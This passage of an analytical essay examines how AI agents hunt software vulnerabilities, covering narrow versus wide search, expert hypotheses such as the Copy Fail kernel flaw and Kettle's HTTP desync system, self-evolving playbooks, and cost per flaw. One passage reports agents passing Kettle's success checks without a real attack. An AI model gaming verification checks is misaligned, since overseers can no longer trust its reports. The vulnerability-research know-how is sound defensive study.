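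A case from Wiz shows the opposite danger. During an investigation of a real break-in, someone gave an agent about five directories that a first scan of the server had found. The agent spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on them and found nothing. The human investigator then scanned again with a list of possible addresses nearly six times as long, and in about five minutes found an exposed administration page that still had its default password. The investigator had seen the agent fail, which gave them a reason the agent lacked to doubt those directories. But the agent could have run a wider scan itself, and instead it treated the directories already found as the only places to look.

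The Wiz tests used models from mid-to-late 2025 and did not involve reading source code. The nearest equivalent with 2026 models is the experiment by Armillotta and colleagues, who also let agents search their 35 repositories. Some agents could explore the whole repository, and others were given the ranked list of functions. The table compares these with two methods that make the model examine every function on the list, either alone or with information about the rest of the project. The average number of flaws per run comes from adding up the published results for each repository.

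| Arrangement | Known flaws found in at least one of three runs | Average per run | False positives per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 agent, whole repository | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7 agent, ranked list | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.8 agent, whole repository | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8 agent, ranked list | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |
| Opus 4.7, every listed function in isolation | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
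| Opus 4.7, every listed function with project context | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |

The ranked list nearly tripled the number of flaws Opus 4.7 found per run, but made no real difference to that number for the later Opus 4.8. Over three runs, Opus 4.8 made 12 correct detections without the list and 11 with it, although the number of distinct flaws it found rose from 7 to 9. With the list, it found four flaws it had missed without it, but missed two it had found without it, even though all the flawed functions were on the list. Most of these differences could be due to luck. The list also more than doubled the false positives for both models.

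The number of false positives is an upper limit, because Armillotta and colleagues counted every finding other than the known flaw as false. Some of those findings may be real flaws that nobody has reported yet.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working as an agent, found none of the 35 flaws with or without the ranked list. When the harness made the same model examine every listed function with project context, it found 14. Armillotta and colleagues explain that agents look at only some of the functions on a list and then stop. A harness that gives the agent one function at a time prevents it from skipping any. Much of the benefit that people attribute to a narrow scope may come from ensuring that every part of the region is read.

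### A narrow task with a wide view

The last two rows of the table differ only in how much information the model had about the rest of the project, and the extra information more than doubled the number of flaws it found. One of the flaws, in the virtual machine management tool libvirt, shows why. A function that changes a timeout setting accepts requests from users with read-only permission, which similar functions in libvirt refuse. Every line of the function is correct, so an agent given only that function would have no reason to flag it.

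Armillotta and colleagues supplied the code directly connected to the function, such as the functions it calls. They also supplied an agent-written summary of the whole project that described what the software is for, who uses it and what it has to protect. Opus 4.7 found 13 flaws without the connected code and 11 without the summary. It caught the libvirt flaw only when it had the summary.

Adding more code to the model's context is less reliable. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested whether models detect flaws better when they see a function together with the functions that call it or that it calls. Of 12 comparisons between different amounts of context, only three showed a statistically significant difference, and all three favoured less context. A short description of a project's rules seems to help more than pages of neighbouring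 code from which the model must infer them.

How much help a model needs also depends on how capable it is. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, used a harness that picked about 150 files from a production program by matching suspicious patterns. They compared simply asking the models to find vulnerabilities with giving them detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions connect. With the instructions and map, the score, which weighted severe flaws more heavily, rose by 86% for the small model Gemma, 36% for GLM, 20% for Composer and only 2% for GPT-5.5. Because the instructions and the map were added together, the map may account for only part of the gains. All the models received the same files, so the experiment did not test how well each would have chosen its own.

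*VEX-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern for the size of the code. Its agents had to judge whether a known flaw in a library affected the program that used it, in repositories ranging from about 44,000 to 1.9 million lines. In the largest repositories, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 still scored about 85% on a measure that combines precision and recall, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83% in the smallest to 71% in the largest. The agents already knew which flaw to assess, which makes the task much easier than hunting for an unknown one. Still, the result suggests that size alone no longer prevents a strong agent from working effectively in a large repository.

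### When narrowing helps and when it hides flaws

Limiting the search to a narrow region of code clearly helps when someone has real information about where the flaw is. That information explains most of Heelan's thirtyfold saving, and using it would still save money in 2026, even with a model that could find the flaw without it. A narrow region also helps when a model would otherwise wander or stop early, as in the Wiz tests, though this matters less as models improve. If nobody knows where the flaws are and the model can organise its own search, picking a region mostly just excludes the flaws outside it.

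Narrowing the search to one region of the code is most harmful when a flaw spans several. *Antares* (2026), which tested models on locating the files responsible for a vulnerability, found that performance collapsed when five or more files were involved, even though the models could often find one of them. An agent that has found one of these files needs permission to search outside its region and enough budget to keep searching.

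People who run large hunts have come to combine narrow tasks with ways for agents to go beyond them. Cloudflare (2026) ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. It reports that the model wandered when told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository, and did better when told to look for one kind of flaw in one function, with a description of the system and of what earlier agents had covered. The company estimates that a single session can usefully cover about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository, or 100 lines. These are impressions from experience, without a controlled comparison. They are also compatible with Anthropic's result, because 45 agents with a forum and a long run can divide up a project, which a single session can't.

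The harness usually does the narrowing, so a person need not choose each region. GitHub's framework starts by dividing a repository into components and noting what each is for and where untrusted data can enter. Cloudflare's harness likewise begins with agents that map the repository and create the first tasks. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains how it tries to recover what those tasks leave out:

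- When an agent notices something outside its task, it starts another agent on that lead and carries on. These extra agents do about 9% of the work, though the share ranges from almost nothing to about a fifth depending on the model.
- The harness keeps a grid with areas of the code on one side and kinds of attack on the other, and creates new tasks for squares that agents have barely tested. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the original hunt.
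- If an agent finishes without finding anything, the harness assumes that it may have given up too soon and repeats the task.
- After confirming a flaw in shared code, the harness looks for other repositories that use the code and starts new hunts there.

Cloudflare declines to estimate its system's recall, but it reports that a single run of its original, simpler system found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the easier ones. Repeated runs of the later system also kept finding new bugs.

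In choosing where to look, a person helps most by supplying specific knowledge that the model lacks, such as which component the company rewrote in a hurry last month. A person without such knowledge does better to name the project and let the harness divide it up. Even a well-informed hunter should leave part of the budget for agents that can search anywhere in the code. In Anthropic's experiment, about half of what the roaming agents found was in code that nobody had thought to assign.

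## Choosing what to suspect

An agent can be reading the right function and still miss the flaw in it. In the file-server example, a hunter who is looking for problems with overlong usernames may never notice that old logins still work after a password change. A good hypothesis can save an agent even more work than a good choice of file, but a bad one can distract it from a flaw it would otherwise have found.

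### A suspicion about the Linux kernel

Copy Fail is a flaw in the Linux kernel that the security company Theori disclosed on 29 April 2026. It lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, and it affected essentially every major Linux distribution since 2017. The flaw arose from changes to the kernel's encryption code in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change was reasonable by itself, and for nearly a decade nobody noticed that together they let users alter the kernel's working copy of a file they were only allowed to read.

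The hunt began with Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori. Im explains that Lee had already mapped how ordinary programs can reach the encryption code. He realised a program can pass this code a reference to the kernel's own copy of a file, and he suspected researchers had paid too little attention to where such memory comes from. Meanwhile, colleagues were using the company's scanner, Xint Code, to find flaws in Android drivers and Apple's kernel. They wanted to try it on Linux next and chose the encryption code because the team already knew it well.

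In the operator prompt, the team named the kernel's encryption directory and asked the scanner to examine every route into it from ordinary programs. They also noted that one of those routes can carry references to read-only files. The hour-long scan ranked Copy Fail as its most severe finding.

Lee's observation supplied a large part of the answer because it identified the data to follow. The scanner still had to discover that the encryption code could write to that data. The write depended on the 2017 change and on one algorithm that stores a temporary value outside its own memory, neither of which the team had mentioned.

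Nobody knows how much the observation helped, because Im reports no scan without it. Twenty one-hour scans, half with the sentence about read-only files and half without, would probably be enough to reveal a large difference. The test would now need a model whose training data ends before the flaw was disclosed, since later models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

The same scan found other serious flaws, including a second way for an ordinary user to gain extra privileges. Im doesn't say whether these flaws involve the data that Lee was worried about. If they don't, the scanner was finding serious flaws in this code without much help from Lee's idea, and might have found Copy Fail that way too. There is also a selection effect, because companies rarely write about hunches that don't lead to a bug.

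Im's company says on its website for the flaw that it swept the database category of the ZeroDay Cloud hacking contest with "Zero human intervention". The targets were Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB. If the claim is accurate, the scanner can form successful hypotheses of its own, at least for software that a contest had already chosen. But the company gives no prompts or failed attempts for these hunts, so they are weak evidence of what the scanner would have done with the kernel.

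### Testing whether a model can have the idea

James Kettle's HTTP Terminator, published in August 2026, describes in much more detail what happens when a model supplies the hypotheses. The system looks for new kinds of HTTP desync attack. Many websites have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server over a shared connection. If an attacker can make the two servers split the requests at different points, part of the attacker's request can interfere with another visitor's. Kettle calls an input that causes this mismatch a trigger. He chose the field because he had studied it for four years and could tell when the system presented an old idea as a new one.

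Before building the system, he tested whether models could come up with a technique he had invented but never published. The technique uses a length limit to reveal whether a front-end server is altering requests on their way to the back-end, where an outsider can't see them. Almost every server rejects a header (a line of information at the top of a request) that is too long. Suppose the limit is 64,040 bytes, but seems to drop to 64,030 whenever the header includes a certain two-byte sequence. The front-end must be making that sequence ten bytes longer.

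Kettle first asked broadly how to detect such alterations. He then asked about one specific kind and ruled out an obvious but often useless answer. Finally, he added the idea that had led him to the technique, which was to compare server response times for an overlong internet address and a valid one.

| Question | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Best available early in the project | 0% |
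| Narrow, with one poor answer ruled out | Best available early in the project | 5% |
| Narrow, with Kettle's own inspiration added | Best available early in the project | 0% |
| With Kettle's own inspiration added | Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% |

The older models focused on response times, which were incidental, and missed the general idea of using a limit to measure something. Kettle concludes that every extra sentence in a prompt can make a model less likely to give an original answer. The missing comparison for Copy Fail therefore matters more, because an expert's true and relevant hint can apparently make a model do worse.

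Kettle doesn't say how many times he asked each question, so the numbers are less reliable than they look. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 20 times in a row more than a third of the time, so the drop from 5% to 0% could be chance. He also gives no success rate for the newer models without the inspiration, so they may have reached 30% because they used it well or because they were better at the problem anyway. The rise to 30% is probably real unless he made very few attempts, and it suggests that advice about how to prompt for ideas can go out of date within a single project.

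### Thirty thousand hypotheses

Kettle next asked a model for new requests that would expose bugs in how web servers keep track of connections. He left out the usual names for desync attacks, hoping for more original answers. The first request it produced was already well known, and many others closely resembled his published work. Some of the unoriginal ones were obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought them new. Repeating the prompt 10,000 times would mostly have produced the same ideas.

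Kettle's solution was to give the model a different small piece of inspiration each time. Researchers in his field often get ideas by reading the RFCs, the documents that define how internet protocols work. He collected 138 of them, covering the web and email, and had the system cut them into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. The model had to invent one to five requests inspired by each fragment. Removing duplicates left 30,000 hypotheses. Kettle chose the kind of flaw and the RFCs, code chose the fragment, and the model chose the specific request.

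The system then tested the hypotheses on 30,000 websites whose owners permit such testing. It takes an ordinary request that always gets the same reply, sends a possible trigger over a separate connection, and checks whether the reply to the ordinary request changes. Kettle chose not to specify what the changed reply should look like, so the check can detect kinds of desync he has never seen. A follow-up test compares the result with known types of attack. The system found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, or about 2% of the sites.

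The most productive hypothesis came from a sentence about how a server should label one kind of reply. Kettle writes that he would never have paid the sentence much attention, because it concerned replies and he had never known that label to cause a desync. In this case, his own judgment of what to suspect would have ruled out the best idea. The exact request the model proposed worked nowhere, but a simpler version exposed over 200 sites, more than a quarter of the total. By contrast, one of the triggers Kettle describes worked on only one site.

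This approach depends on tests that cost almost nothing. If every hypothesis needed a $20 agent run, roughly the cost of the OpenBSD runs by Carlini and colleagues, testing 30,000 of them on a single target would cost $600,000. Even Kettle's system can't try everything. It can combine and vary its triggers to produce over a billion for each site, but it sends each site less than one request per second, so at two requests per trigger, a billion would take more than 60 years.

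The models were much worse at judging whether an attack had worked. Even the strongest ones mistook normal server behaviour for a flaw, which Kettle considers a novice's mistake. He could not correct this by changing the prompt, so he had to change the tools and let ordinary code decide whether an attack had succeeded. At first, the agents passed the code's checks without a real attack, but he tightened the checks until no false positives remained.

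With a reliable check, the system could also work on a narrower research question. Kettle had an agent suggest ways to make one type of desync attack more dependable. It came up with sixteen, and the system tried all of them on every target. Only one worked, but it was new and highly effective.

### How one surprise leads to the next

Kettle uses the term "discovery cascade" for the practice of using each discovery as a source of new hypotheses. He asks of every finding how he could detect similar behaviour elsewhere and whether its cause makes other attacks possible. He had always done this without thinking about it, and realised how important it was only when he looked at the system's logs, which recorded the chain of events behind each discovery.

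One chain started when a bug in Kettle's own harness garbled a request before sending it. By luck, the garbled request made an investment website leak some of its memory. The desync check flagged the leak only because the site's replies happened to vary. Kettle realised that the system must be causing other dangerous behaviour and failing to flag it, so he added a check for replies that mixed text with unreadable data.

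The new check found more leaks and one reply that made no sense. He investigated it by hand and found that the server was sending two replies to a single request. He saw this as a possible new class of desync, though he couldn't exploit it on that site. When he added checks to look for more cases, they flagged a different bug, a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, a widely used web server. The request that triggered it came from a model that had not followed its instructions and had written a different kind of attack, which the system then altered at random.

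Another chain began when a software maker asked Kettle for a simpler way to reproduce a flaw. While working on one, he thought of a new check, which soon flagged strange behaviour on a Meta server. He mentioned the trigger to two collaborators, who used it to break into a login server at another organisation. He then wondered why his own system had missed that server, and discovered that another bug in his harness had been spoiling every request of this type. Once he fixed it, the system could test a large group of triggers that the model had invented months earlier. One of them worked on most of a bank's public websites.

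Kettle also tried to automate the cascade. For each finding, he gave a model the evidence and the RFC fragment that had inspired it, and asked for possible explanations and their wider implications. The model made useful small connections but struggled to make larger ones that he could see. Replying "You're not thinking big enough" helped slightly. The resulting new triggers led to only a few small findings, perhaps because the original 30,000 already covered most of the ideas in the RFCs.

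The model also suggested attacks outside the desync field, which Kettle reviewed by hand. One led to what he considers one of the project's most significant discoveries. While explaining why the reply label had worked so well, the model noted that some servers use the same code to read requests and replies, so they can apply a rule meant for replies to a request. In some runs, it also proposed that an attacker could misuse any feature for processing replies by putting it in a request. Kettle realised that this explained odd behaviour he had noticed before. He searched for earlier work and found only a partial overlap with research on one server. He named the idea shared-parser confusion.

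### What Kettle added

| Discovery | The system's part | Kettle's part |
|---|---|---|
| Many new triggers | Invented and confirmed them | Chose the field and the documents, and built the loop |
| A way to make one attack more dependable | Proposed sixteen ideas and tested them all | Chose the problem |
| A new pattern of repeated headers | Invented triggers that use it and later confirmed them | Found and fixed the bug that was blocking the tests |
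| Apache Traffic Server zero-day | Produced the trigger | Added the checks that flagged it |
| Two replies to one request | Flagged a strange reply | Worked out what was happening |
| Shared-parser confusion | Proposed the idea in some runs | Recognised its importance and validated it |

Kettle counts the discoveries in the first three rows as autonomous. That is fair for the first two but generous for the repeated headers. The model generated the idea by itself, but the system would have kept spoiling the tests if Kettle hadn't asked why it had missed a vulnerable server.

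In *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), a summary of the project for his employer, the software company PortSwigger, Kettle writes that the system's real power comes from putting a researcher back in "at exactly one point", the cascade. But he also chose the field, wrote the prompts, designed the checks and repaired the harness, so the claim makes more sense as advice about where a person should spend time once the loop is running.

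Even so, it rests on one very experienced researcher in one field. The design could not show how much Kettle added, because he did not compare his cascade with an automated one given the same time and budget, or with one run by a less experienced person. Web protocols also suit this method unusually well, because thousands of pages of public documents supply ideas and a quick automatic test can confirm them.

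Some of his contribution may be easy to automate. In the Apache chain, much of his work was adding checks to the program. He thinks the system might have managed a similar chain alone if he had stored the checks as data it could edit. Stronger models may also make some of the leaps that the models he used could not, as the rediscovery test suggests. The conclusion also suits his employer, which sells tools to human security testers. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) uses the same findings to explain the approach behind PortSwigger's new AI testing product.

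The details of the discoveries are stronger evidence for Kettle's view. The system had already written down the idea of shared-parser confusion, and it had invented the repeated-header triggers months before anyone used them. In both cases, a person was needed to recognise that an idea was important or that a result was missing. A program can test whether a trigger works, but there is no automatic test for whether a strange reply deserves a week of attention. Lee made the same kind of judgement when he decided that one route into the kernel's encryption code deserved a closer look.

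### Playbooks that agents write for themselves

If expertise consists partly of habits, such as which mistakes to suspect first and when to abandon a lead, someone could write those habits down for an agent to follow. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, tested whether agents could write such guidance themselves. Their system, EvoHunt, starts with an empty playbook, a set of text files that an agent reads before and during a hunt. One agent searches a project for flaws, another compares its findings with a known flaw in that project, and a third revises the playbook to address what went wrong. EvoHunt then tests the old and new versions on the next batch of projects and keeps the better one.

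They ran this process on 813 public notices of serious flaws from 2023 to 2025 and tested the finished playbooks on 371 notices from the first four months of 2026. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, each developed its own playbook. An agent scored only if it found the flaw described in the notice, in the same component and with the same underlying cause.

GPT-5.4 found 6 of the 371 flaws with an empty playbook and 23 with the evolved one. That gain is too large to be luck in the test runs, but each playbook evolved only once, and another attempt might have produced a better or worse one. GLM-5.1's count rose only from 36 to 42, which could easily be chance. But it demonstrated a complete attack for 31 of those flaws, up from 18, so its playbook may have helped it more with proving flaws than with finding them.

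Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that GPT-5.4 mostly learned to judge its findings. To check this, they examined samples of findings that an AI judge had accepted as serious but that did not match the target flaw. For GPT-5.4, false positives fell from 5 of 17 to 0 of 25. This is a clear improvement, although 0 of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 11%. For GLM-5.1, the rate stayed at around 45%.

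The two playbooks had turned into quite different search strategies. GPT-5.4's has the agent focus on three to six parts of a project at a time and produce a working attack before reporting anything. GLM-5.1's has the agent work through a long list of mistakes and repeatedly tells it to continue after finding a flaw. Both strategies helped two smaller Qwen models, but GLM-5.1's helped them more, probably because it spells out each step, whereas GPT-5.4's leaves many decisions to the agent.

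A playbook can also steer an agent away from flaws. Wang and colleagues report that in roughly 2–7% of cases, an agent found the target with an empty playbook but missed it with an evolved one. If the upper figure is a share of all 371 cases, it equals about 26 cases and must refer to GLM-5.1, because no other agent found more than nine targets with an empty playbook. GLM-5.1 would then have lost about 26 of the 36 flaws it found with an empty playbook and gained about 32 others. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since two runs with identical instructions also differ. Still, the two sets of runs together would have found about 68 flaws, compared with 42 for the evolved playbook alone, which is a good reason to run some agents without one.

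The evolution cost about $1,400 and needed no expert to write the advice. But the agents had to learn from the 813 notices, each of which described a flaw that somebody had already found.

### A catalogue that a person curated

Kawakoya and colleagues gave a human analyst a larger role. Besides the guide to where flaws cluster, the analyst and an AI system produced a catalogue of 13 patterns to suspect. In one pattern, a program reads two related values from a file and never checks that they agree. In another, the program calculates a safe limit and then reads a different range. Five of the patterns account for 65% of the past flaws in the study. Three patterns have no direct counterpart in an established set of rules for writing secure C, partly because those rules tend to deal with one operation at a time.

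The guide to location also contains hypotheses. It places 63% of the functions that developers later repaired within the top 22% of its ranking, and two simple rules alone achieve 61%. One flags loops that step through a block of memory without a clear limit, and the other flags values that go straight from a file's header into use as lengths or counts. Both rules describe a suspected mistake, so looking for code that fits a likely mistake was a better way to choose a region than relying on the file's general role.

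The guide and the catalogue together helped an agent less on a stricter measure, which counts only the exact cause that developers repaired. The number of flaws it found, averaged across three AI judges, rose from 11.7 to 13.3 out of 108. For the 15 flaws in very large projects, the agent never reached the right function, with or without the guide and catalogue.

The catalogue worked best when the agent already had the right file. In a separate test, Kawakoya and colleagues gave agents the flawed file, with or without the catalogue. For the 21 flaws in files of 5,000 lines or more, agents with the catalogue made a related finding in the right function in about five more cases than agents without it. When agents had both the guide and the catalogue but had to find the same files themselves, they succeeded with none of the 21. They often failed to open the right file, and when they did, they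 stopped before reaching the flawed function.

Kawakoya and colleagues blame this mainly on the form that came with the catalogue, which had a slot for each of the 13 patterns. Agents tended to treat a partly completed form as a sign that they had finished, even though they had room to read more and instructions not to stop. GLM-5.1's evolved playbook contains many rules against this kind of early stopping. Anyone who gives an agent a list of suspicions should therefore say that the list is only a starting point, and check that the agent doesn't treat it as the whole task.

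The project also partly shows what the analyst contributed. Kawakoya and colleagues had AI systems repeat the process with the same framing, and all 15 runs they checked produced an equivalent kind of pattern catalogue, though never with the same names. On its own, the AI tended to split categories too finely and could not determine when to stop. The analyst noticed that a list of patterns would not show anyone where to start, settled on one version, and decided when it was complete. But only one analyst did this, so nobody knows whether another would have produced an equally useful catalogue.

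### How much written advice helps

The table compares the two projects on their strict measures, which both require the agent to identify the known flaw's actual cause.

| Agent | Source of the advice | Flaws found without it | Flaws found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Its own playbook | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own playbook | 9.7% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.4's playbook | 2.4% | 5.1% |
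| Qwen3.6-27B | GLM-5.1's playbook | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-5.4's playbook | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GLM-5.1's playbook | 1.1% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Human-curated guide and catalogue | 10.8% | 12.3% |

The tests used different flaws, programming languages and judges, so the rows can't show whether a person or an agent writes better advice. The two agents that already found about 10% of the flaws gained only about 1.6 percentage points, whoever wrote the advice, while most of the agents that started below 3% gained more. Galea Curmi and Wilde's detailed instructions similarly helped a small model far more than they helped GPT-5.5. General advice about common mistakes seems to matter less for an agent that can already recognize them or searches thoroughly by itself.

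Lee's observation was a different kind of knowledge. It concerned one route into one part of the kernel, and he had it because he had studied that code. A catalogue of past mistakes would not have contained it, since no one had yet published a flaw of this kind there. Now that Theori has described Copy Fail, anyone can add an instruction to a playbook for agents to check where shared memory comes from and whether the code can write to it. EvoHunt could do this automatically, because Wang and colleagues designed it to keep learning from new disclosures.

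## Comparing the productivity of the arrangements

An expert such as Lee or Kettle can clearly contribute to a hunt. But expert time is scarce and expensive, and a team might find more flaws by spending the same money on agents that search unaided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the team counts flaws and cost.

### Ways to measure productivity

Valid flaws per token is the easiest measure to record, but token prices differ between models. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a harness that used about 10 million tokens to investigate a moderately sized program with Anthropic's Opus or Sonnet. The investigation cost $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet. With the open-weight GLM 5.1, the harness used 27 million tokens, but the cost was close to Sonnet's. Token counts are therefore most useful for comparing runs of the same model.

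Costs in dollars can be compared across models, but published figures usually cover only the model's fees. A full comparison also has to include expert hours. In a hypothetical example, a team searches one large program for bugs in two ways. In the guided hunt, an expert chooses which functions to examine and what bugs to suspect in them, and agents test those suspicions. In the autonomous hunt, agents search the whole program and an expert only checks their reports.

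| | Guided | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Valid flaws | 4 | 12 |
| Model cost | $200 | $6,000 |
| Expert hours | 20 | 30 |
| Model cost per flaw | $50 | $500 |
| Expert hours per flaw | 5 | 2.5 |

The guided hunt finds ten times as many flaws per dollar of model use, while the autonomous hunt finds twice as many per expert hour. If an expert hour costs *w* dollars, the full cost of one flaw is:

- guided: 50 + 5*w*
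- autonomous: 500 + 2.5*w*

The guided and autonomous hunts both cost $950 per flaw when an expert hour costs $180. At $60 an hour, the guided hunt is cheaper, at $350 per flaw compared with $650. At $300 an hour, the autonomous hunt is cheaper, at $1,250 per flaw compared with $1,550.

The break-even wage is the extra model cost per flaw divided by the expert hours saved per flaw, here $450 ÷ 2.5, or $180 an hour. If model prices halved, it would fall to $90. False positives can matter more than prices because experts have to check them. If checking in the autonomous hunt took 60 hours instead of 30, both hunts would need five expert hours per flaw, and the guided hunt would be cheaper at any wage.

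Cost per flaw isn't everyone's main concern. An attacker may need only one flaw, while a maintainer may prefer to find 12 at a higher cost each rather than 4 at a lower cost, because any flaw the hunt misses stays in the code.

A simple count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a critical one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) scored flaws by severity: 8 points for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium and 2 for low. On that scale, four critical flaws would score 32 and twelve low ones 24.

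Novelty matters too, because a second report of the same flaw adds little. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks. If many people run similar agents on the same projects, duplicate reports will probably become more common, and an expert's unusual guess about where to look will become more valuable.

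### Agents working alone

XBOW's results depend on the measure. Its 72% precision on HackerOne falls to 49% if duplicates don't count. A third of the reports from the previous 90 days that companies had graded were critical or high severity. XBOW doesn't report its model costs or the hours its staff spent selecting websites and reviewing reports, so outsiders can't calculate how many flaws it found per dollar or per expert hour.

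Mythos Preview has a better confirmed record. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic ran the model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidates. By May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and upheld 1,726, a rate close to the 90.6% that Lbath and colleagues use. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119.

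Echo, the software security company that compiled these figures, warns that the 1,900 candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. If they were the most convincing ones and only half of the others are real, about 53% of the whole set would be real. That would still be some 12,300 flaws, but someone would have to check nearly two candidates to find each one.

The most direct comparison of agents and people used a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours searching it for vulnerabilities, and ran several agents on the same kind of virtual machine the professionals used. They built one of the agent harnesses, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents and a separate step tries to reproduce each finding before submission.

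ARTEMIS ran in two configurations, each scored on its first ten hours. One, which used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The other, which used only GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid, and five people ranked above it. Eight of the ten people submitted no invalid findings.

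The overall score combined severity with technical difficulty. Ranked by valid findings alone, the better configuration would have come third, behind two people who found 13 each. The ten people together found 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Most of these were found by only one or two people each, so no single searcher came close to covering the network.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester. Those variants may not include the one that came second. Ten hours at $18 an hour cost $180, or $20 to $30 per valid finding, depending on the configuration. But a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they threatened the network. At $60 an hour, that supervision would have cost $600, more than three times as much as the agents. A company that runs agents on its own live systems may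 want the same precaution.

The organisers of this contest chose the network, and each person or agent decided where in it to look, so the contest did not test expert direction of agents. It showed that some agents could compete with unaided professionals, even with models from 2025. The harness made a large difference. OpenAI's own coding agent, running the same GPT-5 model, stopped in under 20 minutes with four valid findings.

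### People working with assistants

Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) reports that a newer model, Opus 4.7, also stops early. A tester at the company could see that the model was able to find vulnerabilities, but with the simplest prompts it stopped while easy ones remained. The tester concluded that a person or a script has to keep prompting the model to continue, and wrote a harness to do so. A loop over files can do much of this work, so it is a poor use of an expert's time.

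Some bounty hunters have shifted most of their effort to building such systems. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, describes one that Joseph Thacker and a partner called JD worked on for five months. The system found 126 vulnerabilities, 88 of them rated high or critical. Companies had accepted or were still assessing 77, had marked 35 as duplicates, and had rejected the other 14.

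These findings were what remained after a lot of filtering. About 80% of the system's raw findings were false, and a second agent told to disprove them lowered that share only to about 60%. At that rate, 112 genuine findings would come with about 170 false ones, yet companies rejected only 14, so the hunters probably removed most of the rest themselves. The hunters also had to solve problems that had little to do with finding flaws. At one point, they used 80% of their tokens trying to log in to websites, until they set aside a computer to keep the sessions open.

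If both had worked full time, they would have spent about 1,700 hours over the five months, or 22 hours for each finding that companies had accepted or were still assessing. Most of that work only has to be done once, so the average time per finding should fall as the system keeps running. An expert who guides one hunt at a time has to repeat the guidance for every target.

In *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*, the pseudonymous researcher xclow3n tried four ways of working with models over about a week and a half. In one, the models tested 12 programs that read a common data format, and reported 200 findings to xclow3n. None was worth passing on, because no software that used these programs relied on them in a way that made their odd behaviour dangerous. xclow3n blames the choice of target.

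The most successful approach began by gathering research on one kind of software, in this case libraries for SAML, a standard that lets people use one login across many services. The research covered 100 past vulnerabilities, 149 attack techniques and 25 suspicious code patterns. A frontier model then checked these items one at a time. On a mature library it made 18 findings, one of which was reportable. On a library that had received little security review, it found 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes, not counting the time spent preparing the research and checking the results.

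*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) also leaves labour out of its cost figure. It describes a 31-day campaign in which some agents proposed flaws and others tried to refute them. The campaign led to four CVEs (numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and dozens of lesser results. The model subscription cost about $250, or $62 per CVE. Agarwal worked on the campaign alongside a full-time job and did not count the hours spent on it. If the work took two hours a day, the labour would be worth $3,720 at $60 an hour, about 15 times the price of the subscription.

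### The case for expert direction

The argument for expert direction starts from the claim that there is more to search than the budget allows, so somebody has to choose where to look. A test by the security researcher Eddie Zhang, also summarised by PentesterLab, suggests that this claim is false for many ordinary programs. Zhang used an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a web tool for managing network addresses.

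A conventional scanner missed the flaw, and so did Strix, an autonomous agent, after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. Frontier models found it only some of the time. But a model running on local hardware found it every time, using a simple harness that went through the project file by file and read 120 million tokens. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file.

At the average prices in APNIC's example, 120 million tokens would cost $1,800 on Opus or $360 on Sonnet. On a local model, the extra cost is mostly electricity. Whether that is good value depends on how severe the flaw is. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12194* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it only 2.3 out of 10, and the affected feature is off by default. The harness later ran for eight hours on the server control panel myVesta and found a flaw that INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12195*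 (2026) rates at 8.5.

In the successful search from Zhang's test, code selected every file in turn, so the test did not compare a person with an agent. A person had chosen the project, as in the Strix run, and this file-by-file search used twice as many tokens. The researcher clearbluejar reports similar success with a scanner that uses local models to check every file, with "no clever targeting".

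Reading each file once does not cover every combination of files, and nobody could afford to read the code of every project in the world. The budget therefore matters most when choosing a project or looking for flaws that span several files, and much less when choosing a file within an ordinary project.

Expert direction also assumes that experts are better than agents at guessing where bugs are. Agarwal's campaign shows how much the choice of project can matter. About 15 agents working on libfuse, a library for building file systems, led to two CVEs, while more than 80 working on the Chrome browser led to none. At libfuse's rate, 80 agents would have produced about 11 CVEs, so the difference is probably not due to bad luck. The rate is only a rough guide, because the agents had different jobs and the method was changing. Chrome is also among the most closely examined programs in the world,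 which may help explain the difference.

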